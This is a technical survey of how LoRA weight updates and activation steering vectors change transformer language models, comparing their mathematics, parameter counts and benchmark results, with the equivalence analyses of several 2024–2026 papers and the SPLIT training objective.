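# Combining LoRA Weight Updates with Activation Steering in Language Models

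## What a LoRA update and a steering vector each change in a language model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and activation steering both change how a trained language model behaves. LoRA changes the weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations, the vectors that the model computes for each prompt. Developers mostly use LoRA to teach a model a task or a style from examples. Steering grew out of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, and researchers have mostly used it to strengthen or weaken traits such as flattery or refusal. Both methods act inside the transformer layer, the unit that a language model repeats dozens of times.

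### One token through one layer

Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, for example, has 32 layers and works on vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. Every later sublayer adds its output to the vector at each token position, and this running total is called the residual stream.

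Each layer receives a vector h for each token. It rescales a copy of h and passes the copy to the attention sublayer, which has four weight matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn the copy into a query, a key and a value. Each of 32 attention heads compares the token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones, then averages their values, giving more weight to closer matches. This is the only step that moves information from one token to another. The layer joins the 32 heads' outputs, each 128 numbers long, into one vector of 4,096 numbers, multiplies it by the fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the result to h.

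The second sublayer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. It takes a rescaled copy x of the new sum and computes

MLP(x) = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x ]

W_gate and W_up each expand x from 4,096 numbers to 14,336. SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers nearly unchanged and holds large negative ones near zero, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and W_down brings the result back to 4,096 numbers. The layer then adds this to the stream as well. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, write the whole layer in one line, leaving out the rescaling:

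h_next = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h))

The post-block output, h_next, is the input to the next layer. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token.

An intervention can enter this sequence at several points, and *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pre-MLP, post-MLP and post-block interventions. A post-MLP intervention changes only the MLP's output before it is added to the stream, while a post-block intervention changes the full stream, including what attention and all earlier layers have added.

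Llama layers also lack biases, the constant vectors that many older networks add after a matrix multiplication. The configuration of Llama 3.1 8B in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists no biases in attention or the MLP. The small models in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) have the same seven matrices per layer, also without biases. This matters for writing a steering vector into the weights, because a bias would be the obvious place to store a fixed shift.

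### The LoRA update

Full fine-tuning continues the training of a model on new examples and may move every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a new task requires is much simpler than the weights themselves. They freeze each chosen matrix W, of size d × k, and train two thin matrices beside it: A, of size r × k, and B, of size d × r. The adapted layer computes

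W x + s · B A x

where s is a fixed scale. A first compresses the input x to r numbers, and B expands these to a full output vector. The number r is the rank, and it caps what the update can do: BA responds to at most r independent directions of the input and can push the output in at most r independent directions. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so at the first training step the adapted model is identical to the original. They set s to a constant divided by r, which reduces the need to retune other settings when r changes.

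A LoRA update has far fewer numbers than the matrix it changes. A full matrix has d × k numbers, and its rank-r update has r(d + k). *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this count and uses r = 8. In Llama 3 8B, W_Q is 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-8 update to it has 65,536, or 0.39% as many. W_down is 4,096 × 14,336, or 58.7 million numbers, and its rank-8 update has 147,456. A rank-8 update to all seven matrices in all 32 layers has about 21 million numbers, or about 0.26% of the model. The share varies with the rank and the choice of matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, a rank-4 update to the query and value matrices reduced the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

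W and BA have the same shape, so after training a developer can replace W with W + sBA and run the model without separate A and B matrices. The merged model is as fast as the original. Subtracting sBA restores W, and adding a different LoRA update then switches the model to another task. However, all requests in a batch pass through the same merged weights and get the same adaptation, which is a drawback when one server handles many users. Hu and colleagues point out that a server can instead keep A and B separate and choose a LoRA for each request, though this requires some extra computation.

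LoRA remains the leading technique of its kind, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025). Hugging Face's guide to reproducing that work, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, summarises the finding that, with the right settings, LoRA can match full fine-tuning using about 67% of the compute.

### The steering vector

A steering vector v is a fixed direction with as many entries as the residual stream, 4,096 in Llama 3 8B. At a chosen layer the software replaces h with

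h + αv

and lets the model carry on. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes the usual implementation, a forward hook, which is a small function that runs each time the computation reaches that layer. The steering strength α sets how hard the vector pushes, and a negative α pushes the other way. (LoRA papers use the letter α for their scaling constant too. The two numbers have nothing to do with each other.)

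The commonest recipe for v needs no training. Collect N pairs of texts, x⁺ with the trait and x⁻ without it, run the model on all of them, and average the differences between the activations at one layer:

v = (1/N) Σ [ h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻) ]

A difference-of-means vector is the average difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used an early version built from a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used hundreds of pairs, because the difference between just two prompts includes a lot of accidental detail. The two prompts in each pair contain the same two-option question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. For example, one question asks the model to consent to a change that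 would make it use more slang. The prompt ending in the letter for "yes" is an example of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), and the prompt ending in the letter for "no" is an example of the opposite. Subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what the two prompts share, including their topic and wording. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt during generation.

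On Llama 2 13B Chat, with 50 held-out questions per behaviour, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. But for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the probability fell slightly in both directions, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 and 0.56. Computing a vector took under five minutes on one GPU because it needs only forward passes, whereas fine-tuning the 7B model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two GPUs.

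Steering too strongly makes the text worse. Panickssery and colleagues saw this at large multipliers and kept to a narrow range. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that the expression of most traits peaks at a moderate strength and then declines, while coherence and relevance drop steadily, approaching zero near 20. A minority of traits, mainly those of format and style, benefited from stronger steering.

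Steering directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many of the dictionary's entries are interpretable, and researchers can steer with a single one. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmark evidence that these entries steer less well than difference-of-means vectors, though selecting the entry carefully helps.

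### Trained interventions on activations

Some methods change activations, as steering does, but find the change by gradient descent on a task, as LoRA does. Three of these methods, from 2024 and 2025, appear repeatedly as baselines.

*ReFT* (2024), short for representation finetuning, replaces the fixed vector with a small function of h. Its main variant, LoReFT, computes

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where R and W are thin r × d matrices (W is new here and has nothing to do with the model's own weights), b is a short vector, and R has orthonormal rows. The function looks at h in r directions, works out what the values there should be, and overwrites them, leaving all other directions alone. A simpler variant, DiReFT, drops the overwriting and adds a low-rank function of h, which makes it close to a LoRA applied to the activation itself. True LoRA cannot go there, because the residual stream has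 no weights to update. ReFT edits only a few positions at the beginning and end of the prompt, at selected layers, and trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. The paper claims the best results of any parameter-efficient method on commonsense reasoning, instruction following and language understanding; arithmetic, which it also tested, is not on that list.

LoFiT works on individual attention heads. It first trains a scaling factor for every head and keeps the heads whose factors grow largest, about 3% of them in the main experiments. Then it discards the factors and trains one offset vector for each chosen head. The result is a set of constant vectors that differ from the usual steering vector only in being trained and in being added at individual heads. Yin and colleagues report that LoFiT, trained on at most 500 examples per task, scores an average of 74.3 on Llama 2 7B, compared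 with 53.8 for the better of two methods that extract their vectors without training. They also report that LoFiT performs about as well as LoRA.

*Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025) introduces JoLA, which gives each attention head a scaling vector and an offset, each with its own gate that takes a value between 0 and 1. JoLA trains the gates and vectors together under a penalty that drives most gates to exactly zero, so one training run both selects the heads to edit and learns the edits.

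Lai and colleagues report weaker results for the older methods. With 200 examples per task on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, JoLA averaged 70.6% on commonsense reasoning, LoRA 66.6%, ReFT 66.0% and LoFiT 56.2%, compared with 53.7% for the unmodified model. On a harder knowledge test, LoFiT scored 27.8%, below the unmodified model's 40.0%. These results may contradict those in the LoFiT paper because Lai and colleagues averaged each method over five hyperparameter settings, which lowers the score of any method that needs careful tuning. New methods in this literature also nearly always score best in the papers that introduce them. It seems safe to conclude that trained activation edits can compete with LoRA on small datasets, but it remains unclear which of them is best.

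All of these count as steering in Adila and colleagues' use of the term. "Activation adapter" is a more exact name for those that, like ReFT, compute a shift that depends on the input. Adila and colleagues train such an adapter at the post-block output and report accuracy within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters.

### Storage, input dependence, switching and cost

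A LoRA is a set of matrix pairs, one for each weight matrix it adapts. Once merged into the model's weights, it no longer exists as a separate object. A steering vector is a single list of numbers, applied at a chosen layer and strength. For Llama 3 8B, at 16 bits per number, a steering vector takes about 8 kilobytes, and a rank-8 LoRA on all seven weight matrices in each layer takes about 42 megabytes.

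The more fundamental difference is that a LoRA update depends on the input, while a plain steering vector does not. LoRA adds sBAx, and x differs at every token, so the update can be large at one token and close to zero at the next. It can learn when to act. A plain steering vector adds the same αv wherever it is switched on, though its effect on the text still varies because later layers process the shifted vector together with the rest of the context. Activation adapters resemble LoRA in that the change they add depends on the input.

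Steering is easier to switch than a LoRA update. A server can apply α = 2 to one request, α = −1 to another and no vector to a third, all with the same weights, and it can change α partway through an answer. A LoRA can also be chosen per request, unless it has been merged into the weights.

One steering vector for Llama 3 8B has 4,096 parameters. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) counts one more for the steering strength, and describes ReFT as often effective enough from rank 4 upward. A rank-4 LoReFT at a single layer has about 33,000 parameters. The rank-8 LoRA on a single W_Q matrix has sixteen times as many parameters as the steering vector, and the one on all seven matrices in every layer has about 5,000 times as many. At generation time, a merged LoRA adds no computation, while a steering vector adds a trivial amount, one vector addition per token at each steered layer.

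### Steering as a form of adaptation

Ostermann and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) argue that researchers should treat steering as a method of adaptation, alongside fine-tuning and prompting, rather than as part of interpretability. They define adaptation functionally, as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements, wherever it intervenes. They rate the methods on eight criteria. A plus means that studies commonly demonstrate the property, a minus that they report a systematic limitation or drawback, and a zero that the evidence is mixed or thin.

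| Criterion | LoRA | Difference-of-means steering | Trained steering (ReFT) | SAE steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability on familiar inputs | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalisation to new settings | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity (few side effects) | 0 | + | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Composability with other adaptations | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
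| Usability | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | + | + | + |

LoRA and difference-of-means steering have largely complementary strengths and weaknesses. LoRA generalises better, but it needs about as much data as full fine-tuning and works at the level of a whole task. A difference-of-means vector needs perhaps a hundred pairs of examples and does little damage to the model's other behaviour, but it can fail when the prompts change, and two vectors that are not orthogonal interfere with each other. Ostermann and colleagues therefore recommend changing weights when the new behaviour should be global and lasting, and steering when it should be local, conditional or temporary.

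They rightly call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive", since they ran no experiments of their own. The plus for LoRA's composability is in tension with their own remark that combining several LoRAs cleanly remains difficult. The row of pluses for reversibility also leaves out a practical difference, which is that someone has to subtract a merged LoRA from the weights, while a server can stop applying a vector even while the model is generating a sentence. The broader argument does not depend on any single rating. If both methods are adaptation, a developer can choose between them for a given purpose or use both.

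A developer can combine LoRA with activation steering in several ways. One is to train a LoRA and an activation adapter on the same task at the same time, which Adila and colleagues call joint adaptation. Another is to add a steering vector during LoRA training and remove it afterwards, so that the weights do not pick up an unwanted trait. A developer can also convert a steering vector into a change to the weights, or derive a steering direction from a trained LoRA. Finally, a developer can apply a steering vector while the model runs with its LoRA.

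Ostermann and colleagues list the interaction between steering and fine-tuned behaviour as an open problem, and an early experiment by Panickssery and colleagues shows why. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat towards or away from each of seven behaviours, then steered the fine-tuned models. For three of the seven, steering moved the behaviour further in both directions than fine-tuning alone. But adding the refusal vector to the fine-tuned model made it refuse less.

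## When a weight update and an activation shift have the same effect

A transformer layer consists largely of matrix multiplications, and one formula covers what a LoRA and a steering vector each do to any of them. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the multiplication as Wh + b, where h is the input and b a bias, and let both parts change:

(W + m₁ΔW) h + (b + m₂Δb)

ΔW is a change to the weights, Δb is a change to the bias, and the multipliers m₁ and m₂ set their strength. Subtracting the original output leaves the shift that the intervention adds:

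Δh = m₁ΔW h + m₂Δb

A LoRA has ΔW = BA and no Δb, so it adds m₁BAh. A steering vector v has no ΔW and has Δb = v, so it adds m₂v, which is the same for every input. Here m₂ is the steering strength α. For Llama, b is zero.

In a two-dimensional example, let A be the row (0, 1), B the column (1, 0), and h = (h₁, h₂) the input. Then Ah = h₂, so the LoRA adds BAh = (h₂, 0) to the output. The steering vector v = (1, 0) adds (1, 0) for every input. The two have the same effect only when h₂ = 1, as at h = (3, 1). At h = (3, 0) the LoRA adds nothing, and at h = (3, −2) it adds (−2, 0), which points in the opposite direction from v.

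In a LoRA of rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so Ah is a single number and BAh is that number times B. A rank-1 LoRA is therefore a steering vector, B, whose strength depends on the input. A LoRA of rank r is a sum of r such vectors, each with its own input-dependent strength.

A constant vector can approximate a rank-1 LoRA if Ah varies little over the relevant tokens. If h₂ is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on three tokens, the vector (1, 0) is off by at most 0.1. If h₂ is −1, 1 and 3, its average is still 1, but the vector is off by 2 on two of the three tokens. So two LoRAs can have the same average shift even though only one of them resembles a steering vector.

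At a single token, a LoRA can always match an activation shift, provided the token's input is not zero. *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (2025) proves this for its own steering method, which computes a small vector for each prompt, expands it to the width of the layer, and adds the result at the last token. The proof starts from this shift and builds a LoRA of equal rank that adds the same shift, keeping the expanding matrix as one LoRA factor and solving a linear equation for the other. But the solution is computed for that token's input. Other prompts have different inputs and target shifts, and a trained LoRA has to produce all the shifts with one pair of matrices. Once there are more tokens than the input has entries, an exact solution generally no longer exists.

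The unified form is also a weak claim on its own, because any intervention on a layer adds some vector to the layer's output. Ostermann and colleagues class steering as a distinct paradigm, and the formula does not contradict them. It is more useful to ask whether steering could also produce the shifts that LoRA training produces.

Xu and colleagues treat a steering vector as a change to a bias, but in their experiments the LoRA is on W_down, the last matrix of the MLP, and the vector is added directly to the residual stream. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) points out that a trained bias usually acts before the residual connection and a steering vector after it, so the two can receive different gradients in training. At generation time, this placement makes no difference for a constant added to W_down's output, provided the layer adds the MLP's output to the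 stream without rescaling it first. It does make a difference for a constant added to the output of attention, because the MLP in the same layer takes the shifted stream as input.

### The gated MLP under a small change

The affine formula covers one matrix at a time. A LoRA on W_gate or W_up changes values that then go through SiLU and an elementwise product, so the comparison with steering is no longer exact. Adila and colleagues use a first-order expansion, which keeps the part of the effect that is proportional to the change and drops terms in its square and higher powers.

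Let x be the input to the MLP, g = W_gate x, u = W_up x, and z = SiLU(g) ⊙ u, so that the output is W_down z. If steering shifts the input by a small Δx, the output changes by approximately

W_down [ SiLU′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (W_gate Δx) + SiLU(g) ⊙ (W_up Δx) ]

where SiLU′ is the slope of SiLU. If fine-tuning changes the three matrices instead, the output changes by approximately

(ΔW_down) z + W_down [ SiLU′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (ΔW_gate x) + SiLU(g) ⊙ (ΔW_up x) ]

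The brackets have the same structure, except that steering changes the input and fine-tuning changes the matrices that multiply it. The fine-tuning expression also has the term (ΔW_down) z, where z is the intermediate vector. Steering before the MLP can't produce a matching term because it leaves W_down unchanged. Adila and colleagues therefore steer after the MLP, where a shift can equal (ΔW_down) z. A LoRA on W_down alone, such as the one Xu and colleagues train, is exactly a post-MLP shift of BAz.

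In general, no Δx makes the terms inside the brackets match exactly. In Llama 3 8B, Δx has 4,096 entries, but it would have to satisfy 28,672 equations for both W_gate Δx = ΔW_gate x and W_up Δx = ΔW_up x to hold. However, the MLP's output has only 4,096 entries, and matching the change in that output is enough. If the first-order map from Δx to the output is invertible at a given token, some Δx will produce any small change in the output there, including (ΔW_down) z. But that Δx would have to be recalculated at every token, and it might be too large for the expansion to hold. The limit on steering before the MLP therefore applies to simple adapters, not to every possible shift.

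### The oracle and the post-block output

To compare places to intervene, Adila and colleagues define an oracle, the shift that would turn the original model's activation into that of a fully fine-tuned model:

δh_oracle = h_FT − h_base

The oracle is useful for analysis but not as a method, because computing it requires the fine-tuned model. It gives each layer a target, so the layers can be analyzed one at a time. If a simple adapter can match the target in every layer, steering with such adapters can do at least what fine-tuning does.

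Fine-tuning may change attention as well as the MLP, and the effects of earlier layers arrive through the residual stream. Adila and colleagues measured how much of the stream the MLP accounts for in a small Llama model on Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Depending on the layer, the norm of the MLP's output was 40% to 70% of that of the post-block output. They conclude that a post-MLP intervention captures only part of what fine-tuning changes, and place their adapter at the post-block output.

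The measurement supports this less directly than they suggest, because the size of the MLP's output is not the MLP's share of the fine-tuning change, and a shift added after the MLP can be larger than that output. The layer's output is also a plain sum that includes the MLP's output, so adding an ordinary steering vector at the post-MLP site gives the same result as adding it at the post-block site, as their appendix notes.

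The sites differ for activation adapters because an adapter computes its shift from the vector it reads. A post-MLP adapter reads only the MLP's output, while a post-block adapter reads the whole stream. In an extreme case described by Adila and colleagues, W_down is zero, so the MLP's output is zero for every token and a post-MLP adapter can add only a constant. A post-block adapter in the same layer could still respond to the input.

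Reading the whole stream has a cost, since the adapter no longer sees the MLP's output separately from the rest. Theorem 3.1 gives the size of this cost for linear adapters. Take a set of tokens, let the columns of X be their MLP outputs, and let the columns of Y be the rest of the stream, h + Attn(h). The post-block outputs are then X + Y. A post-MLP adapter with matrix A_p adds A_pX. The best a post-block adapter with matrix A can do to imitate it is

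min over A of ‖A(X + Y) − A_pX‖² / ‖A_pX‖² = Σᵢ (σᵢ² / Σⱼσⱼ²) sin²θᵢ

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The left side is the error of a linear regression: it is the fraction of the wanted shift that the post-block outputs cannot predict. For the right side, a singular value decomposition splits A_pX into separate patterns, each a profile of high and low values across the tokens. The singular value σᵢ is the size of pattern i, and θᵢ is the angle between that pattern and the closest one that can be built from X + Y. (Adila and colleagues call the θᵢ principal angles, but this is the quantity their proof computes.) A pattern at 0° costs nothing, and one at 90° is lost completely. If patterns with 90% of the total squared size sit at 0° and the rest at 30°, the error is 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5%.

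The error is zero when the MLP outputs and the rest of the stream lie in subspaces that share only the zero vector, because a post-block adapter can then filter out the rest of the stream and apply A_p to the MLP output alone. Adila and colleagues say that this condition is too strong for most real activations. When it doesn't hold, they expect the error to be small if the MLP preserves the geometry of the data, so that tokens close together in the full stream get similar shifts from A_p.

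They also expect the error to be small when the part of the stream that bypasses the MLP is small. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for the post-block site, which depends on that part being large. The theorem is also limited to comparing two places to steer, and does not bound how far an adapter at either place remains from a fine-tuned model.

### Where the first-order argument stops

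A first-order expansion is accurate only for small changes. Suppose an MLP has a single number x as its input and all three weights equal to 1, and, for simplicity, SiLU is replaced with a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged. For positive x, the output is x². At x = 2, the expansion predicts that a shift of Δx changes the output by 4Δx. A shift of 0.1 changes it by 0.41, against a prediction of 0.40. A shift of 1 changes it by 5 instead of the predicted 4, and a shift of 2 changes it by 12 instead of 8. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their link between weights and activations is local and may not hold when changes are large or higher-order effects dominate.

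As evidence that the approximation holds in real training, the paper compares linear and non-linear adapters on Winogrande, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The two kinds perform about equally well at every rank in models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, accuracy drops and varies more at the higher ranks. The paper interprets these results as showing that linear shifts are mostly sufficient. This evidence is indirect, because an adapter can be linear in its input and still add a shift far too large for the expansion to be accurate, and two adapters can reach the same accuracy without either reproducing the fine-tuned activations.

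The benchmark results do not settle where to intervene either. Post-block steering comes within 0.4% to 1.5% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, according to the ICML 2026 abstract by Adila and colleagues. But the method intervenes at every layer by default, and Adila and colleagues state that their gains do not separate where they intervene from how. Their comparison with ReFT applies both methods at every layer, but ReFT also acts on the residual stream, so the comparison mainly tests the form of the adapter. The analysis is more convincing in explaining why weight changes and activation shifts are not interchangeable, which is also the starting point for training the two together.

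### How behaviour responds as the change grows

Steering often uses strengths well beyond the range where a first-order argument holds. To measure the effects at those strengths, Xu and colleagues trained weight updates, LoRAs and vectors to promote a concept, then varied the multiplier m on each.

Each test item has a prompt and two written answers, one that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. Let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. Xu and colleagues compute

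preference log-odds = log (P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = log [ (P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋) ]

Preference measures how far the model leans towards the concept. Utility is meant to capture whether the model gives a coherent answer to the task, whichever way it leans. Suppose steering moves P₊ from 0.03 to 0.018 and P₋ from 0.01 to 0.002. Preference rises from 1.10 to 2.20 because the favourable answer is now nine times as likely as the other, up from three times. Utility falls from −3.18 to −3.89 because the combined probability of the two answers halves.

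These definitions rest on the assumption that preference and utility are independent for a given prompt. They also make utility a narrow measure, because a fluent, relevant answer that matches neither reference text lowers it. A model that only words its reviews differently will therefore appear to have lost some competence.

Xu and colleagues ran the experiments on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The weight updates and LoRAs change only W_down. The data come from a classification task on psychopathic traits, an open-ended task on power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. They trained each form of intervention with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with RePS, the preference-based objective from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They also included difference-of-means vectors.

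All three forms gave curves of similar shape. Preference changed roughly linearly with m while m was small, then bent and leveled off. Utility was highest near m = 0, stayed near its maximum over a narrow range, and declined on both sides until it leveled off. In some settings, moving m slightly away from 0 in one direction raised utility a little.

To describe the curves, Xu and colleagues use a decay factor

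D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

with separate values of m₀, L and p for positive and negative m. They model preference as (km + β)D(m) + c, where k reflects how well the shift lines up with the preference direction, and utility as a constant times D(m) plus another constant. The fits are close. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, averages between 0.94 and 0.99 across the three datasets for preference and between 0.98 and 0.99 for utility, whichever form and training method they use. The worst single case is 0.83, for a LoRA trained with RePS on the psychopathy data.

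The preference curve has nine adjustable parameters and can take several shapes, so a close fit is weaker evidence for it. It levels off at a new height when p = ½, falls back when p is larger, and keeps rising when p is smaller. A harder test is to fit the curve on training data and use it, unchanged, to predict the test data. On the AxBench concepts, the R² for preference in this test is between 0.65 and 0.80 for vectors. For LoRAs it is 0.74 in one case and negative in the other three, meaning the curve predicts worse than a flat line at the average. For full updates to W_down it is always negative, and as low as −12.03. On the other two datasets, the curve predicts LoRAs much better, with R² from 0.83 to 0.99, but it fails for one vector, the difference of means for psychopathy on Gemma (R² = −0.14).

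Xu and colleagues suggest that updates which depend on the input are more sensitive to a change of test data. This fits the algebra, since scaling a vector by m shifts the activations equally far for every prompt, while the shift from scaling a LoRA by m depends on the prompt. But the AxBench test set has only eight items per concept, so some of the failures may be noise. The evidence is good that the three forms share a general shape of response, but much weaker that a curve measured on one set of prompts will predict a LoRA's effect on another.

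### The activation-manifold explanation

Xu and colleagues explain the shape geometrically. They propose that activations from ordinary text lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, the activation manifold, and that the later layers have learned to process only vectors close to it. Steering moves an activation along a straight line. A short move mostly changes the preference, but a longer one takes the activation off the manifold, where the later layers process it poorly and both preference and utility decline.

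Xu and colleagues assume most of this account, including that the manifold exists, that the later layers work less well farther from it, that the average distance from it grows with |m|, and that this distance is the main cause of the damage. They also assume that a preference shift has almost no component along the direction that governs utility. They chose the formula for D(m) because it is smooth and falls off gradually, and they got m₀ and L by fitting the curves, not by measuring distance to a manifold. The good fits are therefore consistent with the explanation but do not test it.

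*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) also supports the idea that steering produces abnormal activations, though in a different sense. It proves that, under realistic assumptions about a model's initialisation and training, a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation that a prompt could produce. The result covers random vectors and difference-of-means vectors. Even if a vector is designed to force a match, the activations diverge at the next token. But the theorems concern exact equality, so they apply equally to tiny, harmless shifts and severely damaging ones, and cannot explain why the damage grows with steering strength.

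A more direct test would fit a manifold to real activations and steer along it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares such a curved path with a straight line, taking 50 steps between the average activations of two concepts. However, the straight-line version replaces the whole activation, while the curved version changes only its 64 main components and keeps the rest of the prompt's activation. This difference could itself make the curved version's output better, regardless of the path.

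Parts of the curve may be explainable without a manifold. Any smooth response is approximately linear over a short enough range. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, from which Xu and colleagues take the near-linear regime, offers a Bayesian interpretation in which steering changes the model's prior belief in a concept. The levelling-off at large strengths has an architectural explanation, at least for vectors. Later sublayers and the matrix that scores the tokens receive a rescaled copy of the stream. Once αv is much larger than everything else in the stream, this copy points almost exactly along v whatever the prompt, so increasing α further changes very little.

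Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the loss of quality from a model that also has no manifold. In their simplified transformer, every context has a freely chosen vector, and a single matrix turns it into token scores. A concept is a set of tokens, and the steering vector is the difference between the mean vectors of two sets of contexts. They prove that, as the steering strength α increases, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls, peaking earlier for tokens outside the concept than for those within it. The few tokens that the contrast between the two sets favours most keep gaining probability and eventually take all of it. The total probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve. Experiments on eleven language models, from a small GPT to modern ones, agreed with these predictions.

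In this account, strong steering degrades the text because the model ends up choosing from only a handful of tokens. That would also lower Xu and colleagues' utility measure, so a drop in utility is not by itself evidence that an activation has left a manifold. Both accounts are reasons to look for a moderate strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add that the location of the peak varies with the context, which is a reason to set the strength separately for each prompt. A LoRA already varies its strength with the input, but training fits that strength to the training data and does not guarantee that it stays below the level that damages the text.

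### Training with SPLIT

Xu and colleagues use their analysis to design a training objective, SPLIT, which applies equally to weight updates, LoRAs and vectors. With ℓ₊ = −log P₊ and ℓ₋ = −log P₋ as the losses on the two answers, SPLIT minimises

λ₊ℓ₊ + λ₋ℓ₋ + γ max(0, τ − (ℓ₋ − ℓ₊))

The terms with λ₊ and λ₋ train the model on both the wanted and unwanted answers to keep their combined probability, and so the utility, high. The last term increases the preference log-odds, which equal ℓ₋ − ℓ₊, until they reach the margin τ, and then has no further effect. The constants λ₊, λ₋ and γ set the balance between these terms.

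On AxBench, GPT-4.1 mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any one of them is low, was 0.50 for the unmodified Gemma model and 0.47 for the unmodified Qwen model.

| Model and form | Difference of means | SFT | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, full update to W_down | – | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
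| Gemma, LoRA | – | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Gemma, vector | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Qwen, full update to W_down | – | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Qwen, LoRA | – | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Qwen, vector | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

SPLIT has the best harmonic mean in four of the six rows and trails RePS by about 0.01 in the other two. It leads in all six rows on both the concept score and the power-seeking task, though on the latter by as little as 3.62 to 3.61 on a scale from 0 to 4. With 80 test items on AxBench, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are too small to be meaningful. SPLIT's advantage over plain SFT is larger and appears in every row. Its advantage over RePS is substantial only for the LoRA on Qwen and, to a lesser degree, the vector on Gemma.

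A vector and a LoRA both trained with SPLIT score within about 0.01 of each other on both models. A difference-of-means vector has the same form as the SPLIT vector but scores about 0.6 lower. For promoting one trait at one layer, then, how the vector was found mattered far more than whether the shift depended on the input. However, all of these tasks reward the same trait in every answer, which is where a constant shift has the best chance of matching a LoRA.

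## How much of a trained LoRA a steering vector can reproduce

A LoRA can add a different shift at every token, but a trained LoRA doesn't necessarily do so. If the same shift at every token is enough to fit the training data, the LoRA may behave much like a steering vector, and a vector could replace it. Researchers have tested this by examining the shifts that trained LoRAs add and by training vectors and LoRAs on the same tasks.

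### Shifts along a single direction

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) studies LoRAs that teach a model more than the training examples state. One training set gives distances and compass directions from "City 12345" to other cities. No example contains the city's real name, but the fine-tuned model can sometimes name the city and answer questions about it. In a second task, the model is trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3x + 2, and then has to describe the function. In a third, it learns always to choose either the risky option or the safe one, and then has to describe its own attitude to risk.

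The model was Gemma 3 12B, and the LoRAs had rank 64. Some changed the MLP matrices in all layers, while others changed only W_down in one layer. The single-layer LoRAs did at least as well as the all-layer ones on these tests. On the function and city tasks, the all-layer LoRAs almost completely failed the test questions, probably because they overfitted the training set.

Wang and colleagues then computed the vector that a single-layer LoRA adds at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They took the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Its absolute value was almost always close to 1, so each LoRA pushed along essentially one direction, although a rank-64 update can use 64 independent directions.

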